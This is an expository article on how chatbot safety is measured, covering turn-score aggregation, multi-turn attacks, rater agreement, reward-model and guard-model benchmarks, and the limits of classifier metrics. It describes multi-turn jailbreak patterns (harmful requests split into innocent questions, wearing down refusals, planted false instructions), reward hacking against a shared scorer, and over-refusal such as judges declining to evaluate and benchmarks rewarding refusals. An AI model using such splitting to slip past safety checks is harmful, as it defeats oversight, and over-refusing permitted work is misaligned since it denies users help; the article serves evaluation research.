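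Suppose the four turns of a conversation score 1.2, 0.4, −2.1 and 0.9, where higher is safer. The user then changes the subject and chats harmlessly for six more turns, each scoring 1.0.

| Conversation | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| First four turns | 0.10 | −2.1 |
| All ten turns | 0.64 | −2.1 |

The six extra turns improve the mean without making the third reply any less harmful. If that reply explained how to poison someone, the user still has the explanation. One attack printed in the study followed roughly this pattern. A rejection-sampling chatbot went along with a harmful inquiry at first, then began to object as the requests got worse.

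Ganguli and colleagues chose the minimum as a lower bound on harmlessness, and report that using the mean would not have changed their results significantly. This is to be expected with conversations this short. In a one-turn conversation the minimum and the mean are the same, and in a two-turn conversation the worse reply still makes up half of the mean. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison, because the released data give the minimum for each conversation but not the score for each turn, and Anthropic did not release the scorer.

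The choice matters more in longer conversations. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran three OpenAI models through 14 scripted ten-turn conversations about emotional distress, five times each. They scored the 2,100 replies with their own company's commercial tool, in which a chatbot judges replies by following written scoring instructions. GPT-4o averaged 8.41 out of 10 for detecting a crisis across all conversations. In a conversation with a minor who was self-harming, it scored 3.6 in the early turns, when the child first disclosed it. GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8 in the same conversation. On an overall score that combined six qualities, GPT-4o received 9.07 and GPT-5-mini 9.20, a difference that was not statistically significant.

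For *SafeDialBench*, Cao, Jing and colleagues (2025) wrote 4,053 hostile dialogues of 3 to 10 turns in Chinese and English and had a chatbot judge rate each reply from 1 to 10. They used the lowest rating as the dialogue's score, as Anthropic did. They argue that one compromised reply can undermine a whole dialogue. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating conversations, also uses the minimum by default and offers other rules for evaluators who care more about average performance.

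Many rules fall between the two. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to combine evaluation scores, describes a family of them called ordered weighted averages. The evaluator sorts the scores from best to worst and gives each place in the order a weight. Putting all the weight on the last place gives the minimum, and equal weights give the mean. Splitting the weight equally between the last two places gives the average of the two worst turns, which in the example is (0.4 − 2.1)/2, or −0.85. Adding six more turns at 1.0 doesn't change that figure either. *Position* recommends the minimum as the default where safety is at stake, and asks evaluators to state which rule they used.

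Other work weights turns by importance. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026), which trains chatbots that handle images and text, generates several versions of each conversation. It gives more weight to the turns where safety scores vary most between versions, which are those where the chatbot sometimes refuses and sometimes complies. This is sensible for training, but a moderator can't compute the weights for a live conversation because there is only one version of it. *MTSA* (2025), a training method that treats toxicity as cumulative, uses the reward at the end of the dialogue. Scoring only the last reply would be a poor substitute because it gives 0.9 in the four-turn example.

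The minimum can be misleading when the scores come from a reward model, because each turn has a different prompt and the training pairs never put scores for different prompts on a common scale. Suppose the user brings up nerve gas at turn 3 and the scorer then scores every possible reply about 2 points lower. A firm refusal at that turn could have the lowest score in the conversation. An evaluator could guard against this by scoring a canned refusal at every turn and subtracting that score from the actual reply's, as Wang and colleagues do for single replies, but this would double the number of scores to compute.

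The histories also differ between studies. The Anthropic scorer read the chatbot's own earlier replies, so a chatbot that gave in at turn 2 had to answer turn 3 with that reply in the history. Cao and colleagues gave every chatbot the same prewritten history, which makes the comparison between chatbots fairer but removes any effect of a chatbot's own earlier mistakes. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trains a chatbot on conversations that it continues itself. A reward model scores each reply given the conversation so far, and the mean of those scores is the reward.

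### How length lowers the minimum

A longer conversation tends to have a lower minimum score, even if the chatbot behaves no worse at any turn, because the minimum is taken over more scores. For example, if each turn's score comes independently from the same bell curve, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the expected minimum falls as the number of turns grows.

| Turns | Expected mean | Expected minimum | Chance that some turn scores below −1 |
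|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 2% |
| 4 | 1.0 | −0.03 | 9% |
| 10 | 1.0 | −0.54 | 21% |
| 20 | 1.0 | −0.87 | 37% |

The scores of neighbouring turns usually resemble each other, so the fall in practice is smaller than this.

Longer conversations tend to have lower minimum scores, and whether this is misleading depends on why the scores vary. If the replies differ in safety, a conversation of 20 turns is more likely to contain a bad one, and a user who reads all 20 is exposed to it. If the replies are equally safe and the variation is the scorer's error, the minimum only reflects the largest downward error in the conversation. A reward model's scores contain both kinds of variation. An evaluator comparing two chatbots should therefore use conversations of the same length, or cut them all off at the same turn, because otherwise a chatbot whose users stay longer will look more dangerous.

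Averaging over a whole test set can give length the opposite effect. *UniDial-EvalKit* lets evaluators either average the conversations' scores or pool all the turns. If one conversation has 2 turns with a mean score of −1 and another has 18 turns with a mean of 1, averaging the two conversations gives 0, but pooling the turns gives 0.8 because 18 of the 20 come from the long, safe conversation.

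Chatbots can also become less safe as a conversation goes on. *SafeMT* (2025) tested models that handle both images and text, in dialogues of up to eight turns, and found generally more harmful responses in the longer dialogues. Cao and colleagues plotted the average safety score at each turn for one type of attack, in which the user argues from false premises. The scores wavered over the first three turns and dropped markedly after the fourth. The effect of length on a conversation's minimum score can't explain this drop, because each point is an average for one turn. But the people who wrote the dialogues deliberately steered them towards harm, so the later requests were probably worse, and the drop doesn't show the effect of length alone.

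Differences in conversation length can invalidate a test. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) examined a set of 1,800 conversations built from CoSafe, a collection of multi-turn attacks. The conversations in the gradual-harm class all had three user turns and those in the other class all had one, so a program that only counted turns would classify them perfectly.

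### How far people agree with the score and with each other

The minimum scores in Anthropic's data cluster around 0 and have a longer tail on the negative side. Ganguli and colleagues took this shape as a sign that the attackers had drawn out harmful replies. The cluster around 0 is not evidence for or against this, because the scale has no fixed zero. The tail is better evidence, because those conversations scored far below the typical score. But taking the lowest of several scores produces some tail on the low side by itself, even when the individual scores are distributed symmetrically.

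The attackers' ratings of their own success provide a check independent of the scorer. Most ratings were either 0 or 4, with 0 more common, and by this measure about 35% of attacks succeeded. Conversations that attackers rated as more successful tended to have lower harmlessness scores, but the scores varied widely at any given rating, so the team reported both measures.

Part of that mismatch comes from the people. The team took 500 attacks on the largest prompted model and 500 on the largest RLHF model and had three other workers rate how far each attack had succeeded. To measure agreement they used Fleiss's kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance would produce:

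kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. On the five-point scale, kappa was 0.32 among the attacker and the three reviewers. When the team reduced the ratings to success (3 or 4) or failure, it rose to 0.49, and to 0.55 without the attacker. If chance would make two people agree half the time, a kappa of 0.49 means they agreed about 75% of the time. Ganguli and colleagues call this poor to fair agreement, and no scorer could match every rater when the raters differ this much.

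Specialists also disagree. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, asked 27 clinicians to rate how concerning a chatbot's behaviour was in single exchanges with simulated patients. Two clinicians' ratings of the same exchange correlated at 0.41, while a clinician's ratings and those of the study's chatbot judge correlated at 0.49. The paper concludes that the judge is at least as reliable as one more clinician. This is possible because the judge's ratings can contain less random error than one person's. If the errors are independent, a clinician's ratings should correlate at √0.41, or 0.64, with the view that clinicians share, and the judge's ratings at about 0.49/0.64, or 0.77. That is a decent result, although it leaves about 40% of the variation in the shared view unexplained.

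Many newer papers report plain percentages of agreement, which look better. Cao and colleagues had five experts check 100 dialogues and found over 80% agreement with the judge. In *DailySafe* (2026), a test of everyday conversations that include images, a judge matched people's verdicts on safety in 269 of 300 cases, or 89.7%. How good that is depends on how many conversations were safe. If both the people and the judge called half of them safe, chance would give 50% agreement, and 89.7% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.79. If both called 90% safe, chance would give 82%, and the kappa would be about 0.43.

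A written definition of harm might get people to agree more often. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) gives a chatbot judge a long document for each category of harm, with criteria, borderline cases and examples. The judge reads the whole conversation and decides whether the intent falls into the category and, separately, whether the content does. A rater who disagrees can at least point to the clause they dispute, which Anthropic's crowdworkers could not do. However, whoever writes the document decides what counts as harm.

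### The size trend and the shared scorer

The study is best known for finding that RLHF chatbots became harder to attack as they got larger, while the other three kinds showed no such trend, but this result holds for only one of the study's two measures.

| Measure | RLHF chatbots as size increases | Rejection-sampling chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' own ratings | no clear trend | hardest to attack |
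| Minimum harmlessness score | steadily safer | safest, but level with RLHF at 52 billion parameters |

The scorer that produced the second row had also trained the RLHF chatbots. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they expected good scores from models explicitly trained to maximise harmlessness. (The footnote actually predicts "low harmlessness scores by design", which must be a slip, since low scores mean more harm on this scale.)

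Using the same scorer to select a chatbot's replies and to grade the chatbot can exaggerate its improvement. Suppose a reply's score is its true harmlessness plus an error specific to that scorer, and that the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. If we generate 16 replies and keep the one with the highest score, it will score on average 2.5 points above an ordinary reply. Half of that difference is real harmlessness, and the other half is error in the reply's favour. Grading the chatbot with the same scorer would therefore show an improvement of 2.5 points, while a second scorer with unrelated errors would show 1.25.

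RLHF uses a different method, but it also trains a chatbot to produce replies the scorer rates highly, including those it rates highly by mistake. Larger chatbots may be better at producing these overrated replies, so harmlessness scores could rise with size even if actual harmlessness did not. The team also trained each RLHF chatbot with a scorer of its own size. If they graded all the conversations with the largest scorer, only the largest RLHF chatbots were graded by the same scorer they had trained against.

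The finding may still be true. The scorer was trained on human judgements, and in the calculation half of the gain was real. The attackers' ratings may also have missed a real trend. A worker might count a minor lapse as a success if the chatbot was hard to provoke, but count the same lapse as a failure if it was easy. Still, the study establishes less than its abstract suggests. It shows that larger RLHF chatbots scored better on the measure they were trained to improve, but the people attacking them did not report clearly less success. The result for rejection sampling has stronger support because, although the scorer was also used to choose those replies, the attackers' ratings point to the same result. However, the team thought that these chatbots were harmless largely because they were evasive.

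The team's main results held in a statistical model that allowed for differences in workers' skill, their platform (Mechanical Turk or Upwork) and how nasty their plans were. They also held when the team used the attackers' ratings to help predict the harmlessness score, so when two attacks had the same self-rating, the larger RLHF chatbot still tended to score better. The analysis can't separate two possible reasons for this: the scorer may detect improvements that a five-point self-rating is too coarse to record, or the larger chatbots may have learned more of what this scorer rates highly.

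To measure how harmful each plan was, the team ran the same scorer on the short descriptions that workers wrote before starting. The scores formed a bell curve around 1, higher than the typical minimum for the chatbots' replies. Ganguli and colleagues call these descriptions "out of distribution" because people wrote them, while the scorer was trained on chatbots' replies. A sentence such as "I will ask how to hurt a neighbour's dog" reveals a bad intention but contains no harmful advice, and the scorer was never trained to rate intentions. Comparing its scores for descriptions with its scores for replies therefore means little. The adjustment for intent is also weaker than it sounds, because controlling for a poor measure of intent leaves much of intent's influence in the results.

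A fairer test would use a grader that had no part in the training. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) moves towards this by having a Google model rate replies from OpenAI's chatbot. Weilnhammer and colleagues checked for bias after an Anthropic judge gave an Anthropic chatbot, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best result of nine. On a scale where 1 means no concern, it scored 1.02, and the runner-up, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 3.02. When GPT-5 played both the simulated user and the judge, Claude's score rose to 1.9. The paper says this rules out favouritism, which is a little too strong because the comparison is between GPT-5's grade for Claude and Claude's grade for GPT-5. A better reason for confidence is that the two companies' judges gave the same conversations scores with a correlation of 0.91.

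### Harm spread over mild turns

Suppose a user asks a chatbot where a named woman works, then when her office closes, which gym she uses, and which way she walks home. Each answer looks ordinary and scores 0.8, so the minimum and the mean are both 0.8, even though the answers together tell a stalker where to wait for her.

Mishra and colleagues define this kind of harm formally. Let g be a risk score computed from one turn alone, with higher meaning riskier, and let G be a score that also uses the earlier turns. A conversation belongs to the category if

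1. the conversation as a whole breaks the safety policy;
2. every turn's g is below the threshold for a single turn;
3. some turn's G reaches the threshold for a conversation.

The stalker's questions are an example of what the paper calls aggregation leakage. In fragmentation, the user splits a forbidden procedure into innocent technical questions. Other users wear down a chatbot's refusals by repeatedly rephrasing a request, drift from a harmless purpose to a harmful one, or plant false instructions early in the conversation that affect later replies.

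No weighted average of the single-turn scores can detect persistent risk. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) proves this for an average that gives later turns more weight. If every turn has the same risk score, the average equals that score however many turns there are. Twenty turns with a risk of 0.5 average 0.5 and never reach a threshold of 0.7. The highest risk in the conversation, which corresponds to the minimum harmlessness score, has the same limitation. Adding up the risks would detect persistence, but it would again penalize long conversations. If harmless turns have an average risk of 0.05, a harmless conversation reaches 0.7 after 14 turns.

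Anthropic's scorer takes all the earlier turns as input, so it is a version of G, but whether it works as one depends on its training. At the last question about the woman, a worker might compare a reply that gives her route with one that declines. Having seen the earlier questions, the worker would pick the first as more harmful, and the scorer could learn to do the same. But because both replies follow the same history, any harm the conversation has already done adds equally to both scores and cancels out of the Bradley-Terry loss. The scorer therefore learns which reply would make matters worse from here, but its training doesn't require the score to reflect how bad matters already are.

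*UniGuard* (2026) generates conversations to train safety classifiers. Its instructions for generating them require that the label depend on the whole conversation, and that a reader need at least two or three turns to judge it.

Mishra and colleagues tested several detectors on synthetic conversations, pairing harmful ones of eight turns with harmless ones of the same length and topic so that detectors could not rely on length. GPT-4o-mini acting as a judge and two small safety classifiers, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, all read the whole transcript and separated the two kinds almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of about 1.0. The researchers also used 750 attacks written by people and 222 ordinary conversations, all with three user turns. On these, Llama Guard 3 fell to 0.695, while Qwen3Guard scored 0.997 and the paper's own detector, trained only on synthetic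 conversations, scored 0.919. The attacks and the ordinary conversations came from different collections, so a detector could do well by recognising hostile topics without following how the harm built up.

Evaluators who limit how much of the conversation a judge reads, or who test only single questions, will miss some failures that build up over several turns. The judge in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* sees the last five turns and rates only the final reply. One of the researchers read the 128 conversations it had flagged in a sample and could trace each to a specific failure. The judge was therefore usually right when it flagged a conversation, but this check doesn't measure how many slow-building failures it missed. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) compared 13 chatbots' safety scores on single questions with their scores on conversations about the same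 subjects, and found a rank correlation of 0.584. Safety on single questions thus only moderately predicts safety in conversation, though the two tests used different items.

A judge can also rate the whole conversation at once, which avoids combining scores from separate turns, but the same rating can describe different behavior. On the five-point scale of *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a 1 can mean that the chatbot gave detailed dangerous guidance or that it refused everything, including the harmless opening request. Conversations also seem harder for reward models to score than single exchanges. *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models* (2025) found its multi-turn test more difficult than its helpfulness test, and combining three reward models did not help. The multi-turn test measured how well chatbots follow instructions, so it is only indirect evidence about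 safety.

Weilnhammer and colleagues made the largest direct comparison of turn scores with whole-conversation scores. They simulated 810 conversations between nine chatbots and users with conditions such as depression, mania or psychosis, and a judge rated each turn and the conversation as a whole. Concern rose as conversations went on, often through replies that would have seemed supportive on their own. Even so, the average turn score correlated at 0.87 with the conversation score. The correlation was high partly because the simulated user stopped as soon as it judged that the chatbot had failed, so few pleasant turns followed a bad one to offset it in the average. The judge also read context that a single-turn filter would not have had.

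Turn scores were useful in that study for deciding when to intervene. The researchers took the first reply in each conversation that scored at least 7 out of 10 for concern, replaced it with a calmer version and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning than the corresponding reply in an unaltered copy of the conversation, and the difference was still detectable five turns later.

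## How well the scores separate safe from unsafe replies

Stepping in at the first worrying reply works only if the reward model can tell worrying replies from ordinary ones. Most published tests instead measure pairwise accuracy, which is how often the safer of two replies to the same prompt gets the higher score. Random guessing gets 50%.

A moderator who flags every reply on the unsafe side of a threshold needs other measures:

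- recall, the share of unsafe replies that the threshold catches;
- the false-positive rate, the share of safe replies that it flags by mistake;
- precision, the share of flagged replies that really are unsafe;
- F1, which combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and is low if either of them is low.

High pairwise accuracy doesn't guarantee good values for any of these measures. In the earlier four-reply example, the scorer ranked both pairs correctly, yet every threshold misclassified at least one reply because replies to one prompt scored higher overall than replies to the other.

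Even a scorer without that problem can perform poorly on live traffic. A test made of pairs often has one unsafe reply for every safe one, while most replies in live traffic are safe. Suppose a scorer has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. On a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe replies, about 95% of the replies it flags would be unsafe. At the same rates, that share would be lower in live traffic, because there are more safe replies to flag by mistake for each unsafe one.

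| Share of replies that are unsafe | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 92% |
| 7% | 58% | 70% |
| 1% | 15% | 26% |

In the last row, 100 of the 10,000 replies are unsafe. The scorer flags 90 of those along with 495 safe replies, so moderators would read more than five false alarms for each unsafe reply flagged.

A high area under the ROC curve can hide the same weakness. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) tested detectors that use a language model's internal activations to identify harmful requests. Every trained detector had an area above 0.96, but with the threshold set to allow 1% false positives, recall varied by up to 34 percentage points between language models.

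### RewardBench and its harmless prompts

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first public benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, and 740 of them concern safety. In 490 of the safety prompts, the user asks for something a chatbot should refuse, and the better reply is the refusal. The other 250 are harmless requests from XSTest that contain alarming words, and the better reply is the one that helps. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program would be an example.

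If every pair counts equally, a scorer that always preferred the refusal would get 66% on the safety part, and one that always preferred the helpful reply would get 34%. Lambert and colleagues found some real scorers that tend to prefer refusals and others that tend to prefer helpful replies.

| Scorer | Prefers refusal, dangerous requests | Prefers refusal, harmful XSTest prompts | Prefers the answer, harmless XSTest prompts |
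|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 93.0% | 100.0% | 87.2% |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 93.0% | 80.5% | 41.6% |
| UltraRM-13B | 18.0% | 66.2% | 94.8% |

The Qwen model is a chatbot trained with direct preference optimisation, and its score for a reply measures how much more probable that training made the reply. It ties with ArmoRM on dangerous requests. Its bias towards refusals shows up only on harmless prompts, where it scores a refusal above an answer more than half the time. UltraRM, which was trained mostly on helpfulness, scores the dangerous answer above the refusal in 82% of cases.

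Few of the reward models in the study had scores centred on zero, so zero would be a poor default threshold for most of them.

### Why a scorer learns to favour refusals

The preference for refusals can come from harmlessness data collected as in Bai and colleagues' study, where workers tried to provoke a chatbot. In a conversation about building a bomb, a flat refusal ranks above almost any attempt at an answer. A reward model can therefore get a low loss on such pairs by learning to score apologies and refusals high, without learning what makes a request dangerous.

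Helpfulness comparisons tend to teach a reward model to score refusals low, since a refusal rarely beats a good answer to an ordinary question, while harmlessness comparisons tend to teach the opposite. This probably explains why Bai and colleagues' helpfulness-trained model did worse than chance on harmlessness judgements, and their harmlessness-trained model did worse than chance on helpfulness judgements. Mixing the two kinds of data works only if the model learns which requests should be answered and which refused. Harmless requests that look harmful are the hardest case, and workers trying to provoke a chatbot have little reason to write them.

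When the score serves as a safety rating, a bias toward evasive replies makes an evasive chatbot look excellent. Ganguli and colleagues suspected that this had happened with their rejection-sampling chatbots. The bias also penalises good answers. If a user asks how much paracetamol is safe to take, a correct answer may score below a refusal, and a moderator using a score threshold may then flag it. An evaluator who scores only replies to hostile prompts will miss this error.

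Small changes in the training data can affect how well a scorer separates safe from unsafe replies. Lambert and colleagues compared two versions of the chatbot Zephyr-7B, trained on the same preference data filtered in two ways. One version scored 74.3% on the safety part and the other 61.0%, a gap the researchers attribute to the removal of refusals from the data.

### RewardBench 2 and the current top scores

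Reward models have little left to gain on the original RewardBench. ArmoRM led the 2024 ranking overall and scored 92.2% on safety. In a comparison in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), the highest safety score is 92.7%, for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. AIMS, a Stanford lab that collects benchmark results, marks the benchmark as saturated on its *RewardBench* page. Higher scores were already an unreliable sign of usefulness by 2024. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, those with better RewardBench scores tended to produce worse chatbots when used in training.

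*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder overall than the original RewardBench. It gives the reward model four replies to each of 1,865 prompts, and the model must score the one right reply highest, so guessing gets 25%. For the 450 safety prompts, the researchers drew on CoCoNot, an existing collection of requests that a chatbot should not simply carry out. They generated replies with a range of chatbots, had GPT-4o judge them against written rubrics, and checked every example by hand. In their sample item, a user asks for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. One reply declines and warns of infection, while the other three give instructions.

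The highest safety score in the paper is 96.9%, for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2. The best model overall, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 96.7% on safety but only 66.3% on following precise instructions. Chatbots prompted to act as judges did somewhat worse on safety, with 90.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 89.5% for Claude Opus 4. Both date from 2025, and newer chatbots may judge better. Safety scores have little room left to improve, although AIMS's *RewardBench 2* page lists the benchmark as a whole as not yet saturated.

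These high scores are weaker evidence than they look. Malik and colleagues describe every safety item as one reply that declines and three that comply, so a scorer that always preferred the refusal would get close to 100%. Such a scorer would have done badly on the 250 harmless prompts in the older benchmark, but the new safety part has no equivalent. The other domains don't test for this bias either, because they mostly compare right answers with wrong ones.

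A few items reward over-refusal. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged six of the safety items. In one, the user asks for a *Game of Thrones* episode script, and the "correct" reply refuses on copyright grounds while a rejected one sketches some fan fiction. In another, both replies that the auditors compared give a reasonable recipe for imitation Big Mac sauce. Six items out of 450 can't change the scores much, but they show that careless labeling tends to favor over-refusal.

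Further training can also reverse the bias. *VERA* (2026) tested generative judges, language models that read the candidate replies and write a verdict instead of producing a number. It trained them further on general preference data, including preferences from the chatbot-comparison site Arena, with no safety objective. Accuracy rose in all five other domains, but on safety it fell from 81.4% to 50.4% for the 8-billion-parameter judge and from 81.1% to 57.3% for the 14-billion-parameter one. Since the right choice on these safety items is nearly always the refusal, the judges must have come to prefer replies that complied.

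Malik and colleagues also found that, across 113 reward models, the overall benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the replies each model picked from 16 candidates. But the seven tasks they used cover mathematics, coding, factual questions, general reasoning and following instructions, not safety, so the correlation doesn't show that the safety score predicts how well a model picks safe replies.

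### RMB and finer distinctions between replies

A scorer that ranks replies for safety often has to choose between two refusals or two partial answers, rather than between a refusal and a compliant reply. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) focuses on such cases. It uses 1,021 red-teaming prompts, mostly from a large collection of real conversations, sorted into 12 scenarios such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. Fourteen language models wrote replies. GPT-4 then listed the features a good reply to each prompt should have and graded the replies on a five-point scale.

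The team discarded pairs with a wide gap in grades, which leaves the harder comparisons. In some pairs, both replies are harmless but one is better. For example, when a user mentions self-harm, a refusal that shows some care is better than a firm refusal alone.

RMB also has a best-of-N test, in which the scorer passes a list only if it ranks the winning reply above every losing reply, of which there are at least two. GPT-4o, which came top on harmlessness, ranked 81.4% of pairs correctly and passed 68.2% of the lists. The drop is about what one would expect if comparisons were independent, since two comparisons that each have an 81.4% chance of being right have a 66% chance of both being right.

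The table sets five reward models' safety scores on the original RewardBench beside their results on RMB.

| Scorer | RewardBench, safety | RMB, harmlessness pairs | RMB, harmlessness best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.7% | 75.9% | 60.3% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 92.2% | 66.3% | 49.7% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 89.9% | 67.0% | 49.9% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 88.2% | 79.5% | 67.4% |
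| Eurus-RM-7B | 81.2% | 69.3% | 54.3% |

ArmoRM scores 4 points higher than Starling on RewardBench but 13 points lower on RMB's pairs, where Starling is the strongest of the five models and ArmoRM the weakest. A developer who chose between the two as safety scorers by their RewardBench results would have picked ArmoRM.

The RMB column is also limited, because its labels come from GPT-4. Human annotators agreed with those labels on 78.0% of a sample of harmlessness pairs, compared with 89.1% for RewardBench's labels. A scorer that matched human judgement perfectly would therefore get only about 78% on RMB. GPT-4o's 81.4% means it agrees with GPT-4 more often than people do, which is unsurprising for two models from the same company. Much smaller judges have since reached similar scores. *RM-OPD* (2026) lists the 7-billion-parameter CompassJudger-2 at 80.3% on safety pairs and 68.2% on best-of-N.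 Small gains at this level probably reflect agreement with GPT-4 and are weak evidence about safety.

Accuracy varied a lot between scenarios. On sex-related prompts, some leading scorers exceeded 70% while others fell below chance, and all of them did poorly on privacy and intellectual property. The chatbots acting as judges sometimes declined to choose, because their safety training led them to treat the evaluation as a harmful request. An average over all scenarios would hide both problems from a developer who cares about one kind of harm.

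Zhou and colleagues also ranked the top ten scorers separately on helpfulness and harmlessness and found a correlation of −0.57 between the two rankings. They conclude that scorers face a trade-off, but the correlation makes it look stronger than it is. Choosing the models with the best overall average tends to create a negative correlation, because a model that is weak on one goal reaches the top ten only if it is strong on the other. Across all 19 models in their results, those that judge helpfulness well mostly judge harmlessness well too. With only ten models, chance would also produce a correlation at least this strong about one time in twelve. The scorers in RewardBench that do well on one goal and poorly on the other are better evidence of a trade-off, and ArmoRM's results there suggest that training can largely overcome it.

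### MRMBench and what the network knows

A reward model may detect that a reply is harmful even when its score doesn't clearly reflect this. Suppose the network computes one number for how informative a reply is and another for how harmful it is, and its final layer subtracts the second from the first. A detailed bomb recipe that gets 3 on both and a blank reply that gets 0 on both would each score 0. A new final layer that used only the harm number would separate them.

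In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) test for such hidden information with a benchmark called MRMBench. They freeze the reward model and train a new layer to classify replies from the numbers the model computes at the last token. The training set is 12,215 examples with severity labels from *PKU-SafeRLHF*. The easy version of the benchmark has two classes, harmful and harmless, and the hard version splits off minor harm as a third. Each version has 1,000 test replies.

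| Model | Easy (2 classes) | Hard (3 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B (reward model) | 90.9% | 87.3% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct (baseline reward model) | 80.4% | 75.6% |
| RM-Mistral-7B (reward model) | 67.3% | 79.3% |
| UltraRM-13B (reward model) | 54.5% | 48.0% |

GPM and the baseline are reward models built on the same chatbot, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct. GPM's lead of more than 10 points on both versions therefore suggests that the preference data or the training method affects how well a reward model detects harm.

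Some of the figures are also unreliable. RM-Mistral-7B does better with three classes than with two, which shouldn't happen, because merging its "harmful" and "minorly harmful" labels would give at least 79.3% with two. UltraRM's 54.5% exactly matches the score of a much smaller reward model, which suggests that in both cases the new layer gave every reply the more common label. Training the new layer seems to have failed for some models, so a low score doesn't prove that the information is missing.

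The team reports that MRMBench predicts results in training. They built ten reward models, trained a chatbot with each, and compared the chatbots' replies to XSTest prompts with those of the chatbot before this training. The reward models' harmlessness accuracy and the chatbots' win rates had a correlation above 0.8. But MRMBench measures a classifier trained on thousands of labelled replies, so it doesn't show how well a threshold on the reward model's own score would work for moderation. A developer with a reward model and enough labels could use the same method to build a better filter than the score provides.

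### Guard models

Many developers use a guard model instead of a reward model. A guard model is a safety classifier that screens the messages sent to a chatbot, the chatbot's replies, or both. Meta's Llama Guard, released in 2023, was an early guard model built on a large language model. Zhou and colleagues took RMB's harm scenarios from Llama Guard's list of harms.

Two papers that propose newer guards, *GuardReasoner* (2025) and *RealGuard* (2026), tested existing guards on replies from the same five benchmarks. The table gives the F1 scores, which come from *GuardReasoner* for the 2023 model and from *RealGuard* for the rest.

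| Guard model | All five benchmarks | SafeRLHF | XSTest replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (2023) | 58.3% | 48.4% | 82.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 65.1% | 44.9% | 90.4% |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 64.4% | 43.7% | 89.0% |
| WildGuard | 77.9% | 64.1% | 94.7% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, loose setting | 78.8% | 64.3% | 92.4% |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 81.4% | 70.5% | 86.9% |

Llama Guard 4 catches 52.5% of the harmful replies, while Roblox Guard catches 86.3%. Roblox Guard is the best guard on average, but it does worse than Llama Guard 4 on the XSTest replies. Part of the spread may reflect policy more than skill, because each guard has learned one list of forbidden content and the people who labelled the test data followed another.

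F1 is also a poor guide to performance when false alarms must be rare. *Granite Guardian* (2024), which introduces a family of guard models, reports that Llama Guard 3 caught 65% of harmful content at a false-positive rate of 10%, 32% at 1%, and 3% at 0.1%. If 1% of traffic is harmful, the middle setting would catch 32 of the 100 harmful items in every 10,000 and raise 99 false alarms. Training on safety labels gives a classifier a meaningful boundary but doesn't make it accurate enough to act without human review.

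*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* (June 2026), by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, is the broadest recent comparison. It tests specialist guards, an OpenAI moderation service and two general models on 7,232 user prompts. NVIDIA, which makes several of the guards tested, was a partner in the work, though Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently. The report gives separate figures for recall and specificity (the share of safe content that gets through), along with F1 and response time. The test covers only prompts, so it does not directly measure how well the guards judge chatbot replies.

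The main score averages F1 over three datasets with different shares of unsafe text. About 44% of the prompts in XSTest are unsafe, compared with roughly 7% in ToxicChat, which consists of real messages to a chatbot. A guard with 90% recall and 5% false positives on both would have an F1 of 92% on XSTest and 70% on ToxicChat. A low F1 on ToxicChat can therefore result from the small share of unsafe prompts rather than a weak guard. The separate recall and specificity figures avoid this problem, and specificity on XSTest shows how often a guard blocks harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

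### Both kinds of scorer on the same replies

No published study seems to have run ordinary preference-trained reward models and guard models on the same labelled replies and reported precision and recall for both. Reward model benchmarks report rankings, while guard model benchmarks report classifications.

*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) tests several models both on classifying content and on picking the less serious violation from a pair. Some pairs come from Safe RLHF data, limited to those in which people preferred a reply because it was safer, not because it didn't refuse. The paper's own model ranked pairs much more accurately than the others, but it was the only one trained to rank, so the result doesn't show how a standard reward model compares with a guard. Removing parts of the training was more informative. It showed that extra examples that differed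 in severity accounted for most of the gain in ranking, but not for the gain in classification. The two abilities evidently depend on different data, so a developer who wants a model to do both has to train it for each.

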